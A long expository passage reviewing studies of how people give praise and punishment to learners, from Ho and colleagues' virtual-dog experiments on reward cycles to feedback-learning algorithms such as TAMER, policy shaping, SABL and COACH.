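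A general bias toward praise doesn't explain these cycles. The average response across all moves was −0.03, so participants used praise and punishment about equally, whereas nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers praised more than they punished. The dogs in this experiment made every wrong move exactly once, which gave participants many mistakes to punish. Cycles were still just as common, because a loop yields a net positive reward whenever the praise for its correct steps outweighs the punishment for its mistakes. Removing people's positive bias would therefore not be enough to make their feedback safe to maximize.

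The slider mixed shocks and biscuits, which look like incentives, with scolding and praise, which are already forms of communication, so participants may have treated the two differently. Experiment 1b separated them, giving 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. The physical scale produced knowing cycles in 36 of 40 people and the verbal scale in 35 of 40. People apparently use physical rewards and punishments to communicate, as they do praise and scolding.

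### Rewarding the place instead of the step

The participants differed in ways that the average pattern doesn't show. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by the similarity of their feedback and found two large clusters and a few small ones. The 15 people in one large cluster rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the verdict reading predicts.

The 16 people in the other group rewarded the dog for being where it was allowed. They praised it for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping onto the flowerbed. Ho and colleagues call this state training. It produces even more obvious cycles, since a dog can collect praise just by pacing up and down the path.

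Neither model had predicted state training. Most of these people had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting to the house when asked beforehand what they would teach. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. Or they may have expected the dog to recognize path and flowerbed as two kinds of place, so that it could learn something about all the path tiles from praise on one.

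Ho and colleagues consider state training consistent with action-signaling in this task, but it would cause problems for a learner that took each signal literally. On the tile next to the house, a teacher who uses state training praises the dog both for going in and for turning back. The learner can tell the two apart only if the praise for going in is stronger or more frequent. About as many people gave feedback on the dog's location as on its action.

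Hardly any participants used their feedback as an incentive. In their 2015 report of the same experiment, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximizing learner.

### When the dog improves

One weakness of Experiment 1 was that nobody saw a dog learn. A good animal trainer might reward every step at first and then phase the treats out, so that the finished behavior contains no profitable loops. In Experiment 2a, 37 people therefore trained one dog over eight "game days". Participants believed that their feedback affected the dog's moves, but the moves were the same for everyone regardless of their feedback. The dog wandered at first, improved until the fifth day, and walked the route perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight, it walked the six-step loop.

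People praised the dog less as it improved, but on the last day they still gave an average of about 0.65 for each correct intermediate step. The loop still yielded +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

Teachers may need more than two perfect days before they stop rewarding, so Experiment 2b gave 41 new participants seven such days. By day 12, when the dog walked the loop, praise for a correct intermediate step had fallen to about 0.43, and the loop as a whole earned +0.19, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

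This is the best evidence in the series for the reward reading, but it isn't strong. The data are compatible with an average total of anything from −0.17 to +0.55, so the loop may still have given a net gain. Ho and colleagues tested only this loop, and shorter ones along the path might still have produced a net reward. They also point out that a teacher who wanted to remove a cycle could do so at once by praising much less, so that even a mild punishment would outweigh the gain. But the participants took many days to cut their praise by about half.

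The decline doesn't fit the simple version of the verdict reading either. If feedback depends only on whether an action is correct, the tenth correct step should get as much praise as the first. The participants seem to have taken into account what the dog already knew. They noticed its progress, since their daily ratings of its ability in Experiment 2a had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Some algorithms are based on the assumption that people judge an action against the learner's current behavior, which would explain why praise fades as the learner improves.

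The two learners also respond differently when praise fades. The Bayesian action-signaling learner gets no information from silence, so it keeps to the route once it has worked it out. A learner that maximizes praise has to lower its estimate of the route's value and may start trying other routes.

### Teachers who see their praise exploited

In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned from the feedback, so a teacher could see a dog exploiting a loop and respond. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Each participant trained a learner for ten days, and a day ended after ten steps or when the learner reached its goal. Participants expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner did on its own afterwards.

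Four of the six algorithms maximized reward. Two were model-free and learned values by trial and error, and two were model-based and could plan with a map of the garden. One of each kind started with neutral values, while the other started with high values for everything it had not tried.

The other two algorithms were Bayesian action-signaling learners. A policy was a choice of one move for each of the eight tiles outside the house. One learner began by considering all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1.

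Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues ran simulated teachers to check that the task was teachable. One teacher used incentives, giving a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the flowerbed or walking backwards. All six algorithms eventually learned the whole route from this teacher, including the action-signaling ones, since the punishments marked the wrong steps. The other teacher praised each correct step and punished each incorrect one, which worked mainly with the action-signaling learners. A person who didn't know which learner she was teaching would therefore have done well to use incentives.

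The human participants mostly taught like the second simulated teacher. In Experiment 3a, where learners took a random action 20% of the time, all six algorithms learned to stay on the path. Only the action-signaling learners reliably entered the house, while the reward-maximizing ones stayed outside, where they kept receiving praise.

The dog's random actions might have confused the teachers by making it hard to see what it had learned, but the same difference appeared when Experiment 3b removed them. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without tracking mud onto a white carpet. People who taught an action-signaling Alex were again more successful.

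In all three experiments, people did worse with model-based reward-maximizers than with model-free ones. Ho and colleagues explain that the model-free learners reached the goal more often because they were worse at maximizing reward and tended to settle for the first decent source of praise. Knox and Stone gave a similar explanation for why their weaker planner sometimes did better.

The participants did not cut their praise in response. In Experiment 3a, people teaching reward-maximizing learners praised correct intermediate steps as much as people teaching action-signaling learners did. Model-based learners, which were best at exploiting praise, even got slightly more of it than model-free ones. In Experiment 3b, teachers of reward-maximizing learners gave a little more praise for the later steps, and in Experiment 3c there was no detectable difference.

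These results largely close the gap in the argument from Experiment 1. Someone who thought of biscuits as rewards for a short-sighted dog should have changed her mind when the dog began circling to get more of them. Perhaps so few did because a dog walking in circles looks like one that hasn't understood. The natural response is to teach it the correct step again, which for most people means praising it again.

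Knox and Stone's trainers, by contrast, punished more when their robot had a higher γ. The two findings may be compatible. A looping learner makes more wrong moves, so the share of punishment can rise even if the teacher responds to each move the same way. Ho and colleagues measured praise for particular correct steps, which shows more directly whether the teacher has changed strategy. Sophie's players show that people can notice when a signal isn't having the effect they want, so the dog trainers' persistence probably isn't a general inability to adapt.

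How a learner interprets judgments also mattered. In Experiment 3a, people had more success with the action-signaling learner that considered all policies equally likely than with the one that assumed each tile had a fixed worth. When a teacher praised steps along the path, the second learner tended to conclude that the path itself was good, and the teacher had to correct this before the learner eventually went into the house. This suggests that a learner can be right to treat praise as information and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

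### How far the result reaches

The experiments give strong evidence that people don't naturally design their praise for a learner that adds it up. The evidence comes from several groups of participants, and from feedback given both on isolated moves and to a learner that responds. It also agrees with the cycles that Knox and Stone found in most of their trainers' feedback.

It is less certain how far this extends to other kinds of teaching. All the participants worked online, for a dollar or two in the first experiments, and taught the same route on the same nine tiles. They knew that the dogs and children were virtual. Giving feedback took only a click, and in the first experiment they could not move on without responding. A dog owner who has to buy treats and spend time on training has more reason to stop rewarding steps that her dog has mastered.

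The models also assume that only feedback matters to the virtual dog. A real dog may be tired or hungry, and either would make pacing up and down the path less attractive. People's habits with praise may come from teaching learners with wishes of their own, for whom a small positive cycle is harmless. Ho and colleagues leave the effect of a learner's own preferences to future work, along with whether parents create reward cycles that their children exploit. They also didn't test how people would teach a learner described as a robot or an artificial intelligence.

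Ho and colleagues also draw an inference about real dogs and children. Both are very good at pursuing rewards, and people do manage to teach them. So either people are completely ineffective at teaching them with rewards and punishments, or dogs and children can take such feedback as communication. Ho and colleagues think the second is likely, and cite as support that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact, though their own experiments measured only teachers.

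### Why praise from a person differs from honey

The experiments are about what teachers do. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier theoretical paper, argues that learners have good reason to treat feedback from other people differently from rewards they find for themselves.

The argument rests on the difference between a reward, such as honey, and the value of an action that leads to it, such as walking to the shop. An animal on its own has to work out the values of actions from the rewards it experiences, often slowly and with some pain. A teacher has usually worked out these values already, and if she can pass on what she knows, the learner can skip the trial and error.

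A learner who mistakes such a message for a reward will count the same thing more than once. Suppose honey worth 1 lies at the end of a three-step path, and γ is 0.9. The values of the three steps, in order, are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If a teacher gives praise equal to these values and the learner adds it up as reward, the path seems to be worth

0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43

This is three times the correct figure of 0.81, because each step's praise already includes the honey at the end.

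Value also supports inferences that reward doesn't. The value of an action has to equal the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. Someone who learns that opening a jar is valuable, but gets no reward from opening it, can conclude that there is something good inside. Rewards don't have to be consistent in this way. Ice cream may taste delicious and then make a lactose-intolerant person ill. Ho and colleagues give the example of a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. The pigeon may go back and forth to get more food if it treats the food as reward, but if it could treat the food as a message about value, it might infer that the button was worth reaching.

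Ho and colleagues also consider what happens when the teacher leaves. Allen's mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences, though he doesn't much like writing that way at first. After he graduates, nobody reads his drafts, but he goes on writing that way. A learner who only wanted the praise should eventually stop, just as it would stop visiting a path where the honey had run out. Allen may have concluded that clear writing would serve his own goals, and so adopted his mentor's view of its value. Or he may have come to enjoy it, and so adopted one of his mentor's rewards, a process psychologists call internalization. Ho and colleagues argue that evolution could favor internalization when the people a learner copies are visibly doing well.

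They allow that social rewards can be useful as rewards. Suppose a hive is usually empty, but approaching it is very unpleasant when the bees are there. A parent who mildly scolds a child at every approach teaches the child the average danger accurately, and much sooner than the bees would. This works even if the child treats scolding as just another bad experience. Using social rewards this way becomes difficult when a task has many steps, because each reward for an intermediate step may require several punishments elsewhere to keep the learner from exploiting it.

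The paper offers this account to explain three disappointing results. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to use the laws of conditioning to explain how children become socialized, but the field later turned to other theories. Biologists expected to find many animals rewarding and punishing one another, but found few. Computer scientists built machines that maximized the rewards people gave them, and the machines often unlearned what their trainers had taught them. All three results make sense if feedback works well only for a learner that can infer what a teacher has in mind. Each may have other causes, though, and the stories about Allen and the honey illustrate the theory but don't test it.

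Such inference takes extra work because the learner has to figure out which goal or plan lies behind a signal, while a reward-maximizer needs to know only how much reward it received.

### Punishment that does no harm

The theory predicts that a harmless punishment should achieve little if punishment works by making people worse off, but can still be effective if punishment works by sending a message, as long as the message is clear.

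*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier summary of the same project, describes three further experiments. In some situations, people systematically preferred a costless punishment to a costly one. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected a person to learn more from a punishment whose purpose was easier to infer.

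These findings extend the result from virtual dogs to how people think about punishing each other. But they mostly concern what people expect a punishment to do, and people could be wrong about how well a harmless punishment would work on someone with a lot to gain from misbehaving.

Research, some of which Ho and colleagues review in their 2019 paper, suggests that people look for a message in the feedback they receive. Rewards that people see as an attempt to control them tend to weaken their own interest in an activity, while positive feedback that tells them they are good at it tends to strengthen that interest. People normally take praise as good news about their ability and criticism as bad news. But when they believe the teacher already knows how able they are, they may take praise as a sign of low expectations and criticism as a compliment. Neither a fixed conversion from signal to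 reward nor a simple rule that praise means "correct" could capture this.

What people infer from a punishment also depends on who imposes it. *Learning from punishment*, an MIT news article, describes a study in which people read about an authority in an imaginary society punishing someone for an act. Before and after reading about the punishment, they rated how wrong the act was, how selfish the authority was, how much it cared about justice, and whether it was biased against the person it punished. Their initial views of the authority and the act affected how much the punishment changed their minds. One observer can therefore treat a punishment as evidence about the act while another treats the same punishment as evidence about the authority. A learner that treats approval as a judgment of its action likewise needs some view of how reliable a person is before it can tell what their scolding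 implies about the action.

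## Algorithms that treat approval as evidence about the right action

Most people in the dog-training experiments gave feedback suited to a learner that interprets it as a judgment of the action. Computer scientists had already built several learners of this kind. The three designs described here differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly a person reacts, how often she is wrong, and what she means when she gives no feedback.

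### Predicting the trainer's feedback

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) designed TAMER for tasks in which a person's approval is the agent's only guide. The agent receives the current state, a list of possible actions and, occasionally, a positive or negative number from the trainer. It uses these to build a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s.

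To fit the model, TAMER has to match each signal to an action. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. In the mountain car task, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it takes several actions before a trainer can press a key. For that task, Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's reaction time was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and divided the credit for each signal among recent actions accordingly.

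Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it so fast. The previous action took place between 0.3 and 0.15 seconds before the key press. Only 0.1 seconds of it falls within the 0.4-second window, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5% each. The agent compares the signal with its prediction for this weighted mixture of actions and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. If there is no signal, the agent does not change the model, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

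The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It has no separate rule for exploring, but Knox and Stone found that it explored enough anyway. A trainer who dislikes an action punishes it until its predicted feedback falls below another action's, and the agent then tries that other action. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

TAMER can be called a reward model, because it predicts a number that the agent tries to maximize. Bahrpeyma classifies it as "reward replacement" for this reason, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts it among the first methods to resemble the modern technique of that name. But since γ is 0, the agent only compares predictions for actions in the same state. If the model predicted an extra 10 points for every action the dog could take on one tile, the dog would behave as before,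 whereas a far-sighted learner might go to that tile and stay. TAMER's predictions therefore serve as judgments of which action is best, though the same kind of model misled far-sighted learners in the mountain car task.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on both tasks. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best algorithms that learned without a trainer had cleared almost none by then, though one later cleared more than 586,000 after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. In the mountain car task, TAMER beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts and performed about as well afterwards. Learning from judgments brought the agents to a decent standard quickly, but the trainers' knowledge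 of Tetris seems to have limited how well the agents learned to play it.

### Judging a game better than one can play it

In these experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features that the designers had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced this sum with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few hundred key presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network in advance, without a human, to compress the images into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct them. Only the small remaining part learned from the trainer. The agent also stored every signal and reused it in later updates, which let it learn more from the roughly 1,000 signals in a session.

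Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to bowl. On average the agents overtook their trainers after about seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. A person can evidently recognize a good throw that she couldn't make herself, so an agent that learns from her judgments can become better at the task than she is.

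### Counting right and wrong labels

TAMER uses the strength of feedback, so a signal of +2 counts more than +1. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses only whether the teacher called an action right or wrong. Its agent also receives a reward from its environment, such as points in a game, and uses the teacher's labels to learn faster.

The method has one setting, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received n "right" labels and m "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of getting those labels is Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule divides the first of these by the sum of the two. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the difference d = n − m:

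P(action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C at 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones (d = 2), this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The result is the same whether the action got two labels or twenty-two, as long as d is 2. With C at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for every d, because a teacher who is right half the time provides no information. If C is below 0.5, praise counts against an action. The Bayesian learner of Ho and colleagues works similarly. With its constant k at 2, it treats full praise like a label with a C of 0.88.

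The formula assumes that the teacher's errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), who tried the method with real people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. With C at 0.8, ten "right" labels that all come from the same misconception would make the agent more than 99.999% sure that a wrong action was right.

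The formula also judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can be right. In their own experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the teacher has exactly one right action in mind, which means that praise for one action counts against the others. The weight of an action is then

Cᵈ × (1 − C)ᵉ

where e is the sum of d over all the other actions in that state. Suppose there are four possible moves, and one has two "right" labels while the others have none. Its weight is 0.64 and the others have 0.04 each, so its probability is 0.64/0.76, or 84%. This is lower than 94% because a single right action among four starts with a probability of 25% instead of 50%.

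To choose an action, the agent multiplies this probability by the probability that the action is best based on its own experience of the environment. It then rescales the products to add up to 1. For example, if the only moves are left and right, the agent's experience might give left a 30% chance of being best. If the teacher has labeled left as correct twice, the probability from feedback alone is 94%, and the combined probability is 87%. If C were 0.5, the combined probability would stay at 30%.

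The algorithm brings together the environment's rewards and the teacher's labels only in this last step. Griffith and colleagues used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 when summing the game's points, and they did not include the labels in that sum. The agent could therefore plan far ahead for points but had no reason to collect praise.

They compared this with reward shaping, which adds feedback to the game's own reward, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher. Scores were scaled so that 0 matches an agent with no teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping. When the teacher responded only half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still did better in Frogger but slightly worse in Pac-Man, where it scored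 0.13 and reward shaping scored 0.17. The reward-shaping agents sometimes got stuck in loops. In Pac-Man, they went back and forth between two neighboring cells until the ghost came close, much like the dog on its two tiles.

A designer has to guess C because nobody knows in advance how reliable a teacher is. When the true value was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned barely faster than one without a teacher. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially if the teacher gives little feedback.

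### When the teacher does nothing

TAMER and policy shaping both ignore a trainer's silence. But if a dog trainer gives treats for correct behavior and never punishes mistakes, withholding a treat suggests that the dog made a mistake. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced SABL, an algorithm that uses this information.

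SABL describes a trainer with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that she misjudges an action. The other two describe her habits: μ₊ is the probability that she stays silent after an action she considers right, and μ₋ is the probability that she stays silent after one she considers wrong. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | action right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | action wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

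Suppose the trainer misjudges 5% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those she considers right, and stays silent after 90% of those she considers wrong. Silence then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a right action, and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after a wrong one. The dog has four possible moves and no idea which is right, so each starts at 25%. It goes left, and the trainer does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is right becomes

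(0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 0.035/0.68 ≈ 5%

The probability of each of the other three moves rises to about 32%. SABL always takes the move with the highest probability, so the dog will try one of those three next time.

The table shows how much the probability that the dog's move was correct, given a single response, depends on the trainer's habits. It repeats the calculation for other trainers, with ε still at 5%.

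| Response | Mostly rewards (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) | Responds to everything (0.1, 0.1) | Mostly punishes (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Silence | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| Scolding | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The meaning of praise and scolding depends only on ε, not on the trainer's habits. In this respect SABL matches the single-right-action version of policy shaping, with 1 − ε in place of C.

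A designer rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance, so Loftin and colleagues also built a version called I-SABL that infers them. Once praise and scolding have made clear which action is right in some situations, the agent can check whether silence there tends to follow right actions or wrong ones. For each possible action in a situation, it calculates

score = α × (praises − scoldings) + β × silences

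and chooses the action with the highest score. The weight β is positive if the trainer's silence seems to mean "right", and negative if it seems to mean "wrong". The agent alternates between estimating the policy and revising α and β until the policy stops changing.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, measured how people give feedback when they train. Volunteers, many of them recruited from dog-training groups, taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded right moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, and in only six did the trainer mostly punish. Responding to both was more common among paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at 85% of those who trained the same dog. Replacing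 the dog with a robot made no significant difference. The trainer's background probably mattered more, since in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use rewards alone.

In that study, SABL learned the right move for all 12 positions of the rat in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that averaged the feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. SABL's advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback, because this version assumed that silence meant nothing, and the dog's moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so there were no loops of praise to avoid. For example, the averaging algorithms added up all the signals for a single move, while SABL counted only the last one, so a trainer could immediately correct a slip.

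The second study tested the value of silence more directly by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 moves in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both studies were small, and only 71 of 126 people in the first and 26 of 43 in the second finished training at least one dog. Those who gave up may have had different training habits.

Misreading a trainer's silence can slow learning more than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with simulated trainers in a larger grid, where the agent had to work out which goal the trainer had in mind. With a trainer who mostly rewarded, SABL needed 65 steps on average when given the trainer's correct habits and 153 when it treated silence as uninformative. When set to expect a trainer who mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after each mistake as a sign of approval. I-SABL, which had to learn the trainer's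 habits, needed 69 steps.

### Telling teachers what silence will mean

A designer could tell the teacher how the agent will interpret silence instead of inferring what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues tested this with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers stayed silent after 30% of actions on average, even though Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond.

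The volunteers first received no instructions about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same moves again in mirror-image versions of the videos, so that they wouldn't notice the repetition. The researchers gave each set of labels to agents that used policy shaping with C at 0.7, and measured the agents' average score over 1,000 games:

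| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

On board 3, the agents lost most of the benefit of a human teacher when people were told that silence meant "good". The wording of the instructions may have mattered. People in the "good" group were told to press the "correct" key only when they were sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, which would have discouraged them from praising moves that were merely reasonable. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the other group also judged the videos a second time and their labels were almost as useful as before. Each group had only 13 people, so the gap might be different with other teachers.

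Human teachers did better than the simulated teacher, contrary to what Cederborg and colleagues expected. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and labeled every departure from it as bad, even moves that would also have won, while people accepted more than one way of winning. Policy shaping can use labels that approve several actions if it evaluates each action separately, but the version that allows only one right action would treat praise for one good move as evidence against another.

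Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence, using the labels from people who had been given no instructions about it. Treating silence as "good" led to the best learning on both boards. It worked better than treating silence as "bad", even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". This seems to conflict with the behavior of the dog-training volunteers, whose silence usually followed mistakes.

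The difference may arise because the videos showed fairly competent play, so an agent would benefit from favoring almost any move that appeared in them over one that didn't. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by labeling every move in the videos "good", which worked better than labeling every move "bad". The best interpretation of silence therefore also depends on how good the learner's actions already are, and the result doesn't establish that people mean silence as approval. An agent could take the quality of its actions into account by starting with a higher prior probability for those it has reason to trust.

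### What these methods give up

An agent that learns only from judgments learns which actions are right but not why. The dog may know to go right on a certain tile without knowing that the move is meant to reach the house, so it gets stuck when the path is blocked, like the myopic robots that Knox and Stone tested.

How well an agent handles a new situation depends on how its designer represents situations. TAMER's model can apply a judgment to states with similar features. The basic versions of policy shaping and SABL keep a separate record for every state, so praise in one state has no effect on any other. This becomes a serious burden in larger tasks, since even a six-by-six version of Frogger had more than 33,000 states for the simulated teacher to label.

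In the larger grid, Loftin and colleagues partly overcame this by giving SABL a list of 192 possible policies, each the best way to reach some goal while avoiding certain obstacles. A judgment on one tile then changed the probability of each goal, which affected what the agent did everywhere else. The agent had something like a reason for its actions only because the designers had listed all the possible reasons beforehand.

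All three methods also assume that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same judgment, apart from random errors. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they fitted the model in a way that could follow such changes. But following them can lead the agent back to worse actions. Suppose an owner gives her dog 0.5 for a clumsy step and 1 for a good one, then gradually reduces her praise for the good step to 0.3 because the dog has mastered it. TAMER's model now predicts more praise for the clumsy step, so the dog goes back to it.

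Policy shaping avoids this mistake because weak praise still counts as a "right" label. SABL can make a similar mistake if the praise stops. For the trainer in the example who mostly rewards, one praise multiplies the odds that a move is right by 19, and each silence divides them by about six. Two silences therefore outweigh one praise, and the dog may abandon a correct move because its trainer thinks the dog no longer needs a treat. One volunteer in Loftin and colleagues' study described rewarding every correct move at first and only some of them once the dog had improved. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for such a change.

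People's standards can change during training, so *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares each numerical rating they give only with others from the same short period.

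## Approval measured against what the learner already does

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL make no special use of changes in a trainer's standards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that these changes follow a pattern a learner can exploit. They think people judge an action partly by comparing it with what the learner usually does, so the same action can earn praise if the learner used to do worse and a scolding if it used to do better. They call such feedback policy-dependent.

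### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on any green ones. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors (Wang, 2020), describes the layout. The grid had two rows of five tiles. The dog started on the second tile of the bottom row, and the goal was at the right end of that row, with two green tiles of grass in between. A bad dog walked straight across the grass. A good dog went up, along the top row and down again, which took five steps. A passable dog avoided the grass but began by stepping left, away from the goal, and took seven steps.

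The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog bad, "alright" or good at the task, and showed an example. The participant then watched three walks and responded to every move with a slider like the one in Ho and colleagues' experiments, coded here from −50 to +50. In the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the passable route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third walk, which was to the left.

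| The dog's first two walks | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Responses to the formerly bad dog differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

All three groups judged the same action in the same place, so the three averages should have been about equal if approval were a fixed reward for that action. A fixed label of "right" or "wrong" doesn't fit the results either. Policy shaping and SABL allow for teachers who make mistakes or stay silent, but they assume that these mistakes don't depend on the dog's history. Under that assumption, most responses should have had the same sign in every group. Fatigue could explain why trainers praise less as a lesson goes on, but not why they would switch from praise to blame.

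A learner that keeps a running count of labels would handle such a teacher badly. Suppose a dog stops crossing the grass, and its owner praises it five times for stepping left. When she later expects the shorter route and considers that step wrong, she has to scold the dog five times before policy shaping returns the step to even odds.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from one step on one small grid. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, though the test statistics suggest only about 15 to 20 per group. The researchers also told participants how good their dog was, whereas a real teacher has to find out.

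### Praise as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function, A = Q − V, as a model of this feedback. A little algebra shows why it fits. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner takes action a, and let Q_other be the average Q of the actions it takes the rest of the time. Then

V = π(a)Q(a) + (1 − π(a))Q_other

and subtracting this from Q(a) gives

A(a) = (1 − π(a)) × (Q(a) − Q_other)

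The first factor shrinks to zero as the action becomes a habit, so praise fades. The second factor is the action's improvement over what the learner would otherwise have done, so a bigger improvement earns more praise. When the learner's other actions become better than this one, the second factor turns negative and the praise becomes blame.

Suppose the dog can leave a tile in three ways: through the flowerbed (Q of 0), by a long way round (Q of 5), or along the path (Q of 10). Suppose also, as MacGlashan and colleagues do in their derivation, that the dog behaves perfectly everywhere else, so that these values stay fixed.

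| What the dog usually does | V | A, flowerbed | A, long way | A, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Long way | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Path | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The long way scores +5 for the worst dog and −5 for the best. The score changes gradually between rows. A dog that takes the long way half the time and the flowerbed the other half earns +2.5 for the long way, and this falls to +0.5 once it takes the long way nine times out of ten.

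Professional animal trainers learn to reduce praise for what the animal has mastered, match their response to the size of the improvement, and reward an imperfect action until the animal can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues consider these habits useful because the trainer doesn't have to keep rewarding everything that already works, and the learner always has a direction in which to improve. Wang compares this kind of feedback to school grades, where a B may delight a student who usually gets a C and disappoint one who usually gets an A+. The pattern could also explain why Cobot's users and the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments praised less over time.

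The advantages in any state add up to zero when each is weighted by how often the learner takes that action. A learner that carries on as usual therefore earns nothing on average, so a positive reward cycle brings no net praise once it has become a habit.

### A person in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. The critic's feedback to the actor is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people's feedback is also roughly an advantage, a person can replace the critic. They named the resulting algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans.

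COACH stores its policy as a set of adjustable numbers, θ. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

Suppose the dog chooses each of its three routes a third of the time. Each route has a score θ, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to e^θ. With α at 0.1, a response of +5 for the path raises its probability from 33% to 45%. A response of −5 for the flowerbed would instead lower its probability to 23%. Silence counts as zero and changes nothing, so a trainer can stop responding to an action without weakening it.

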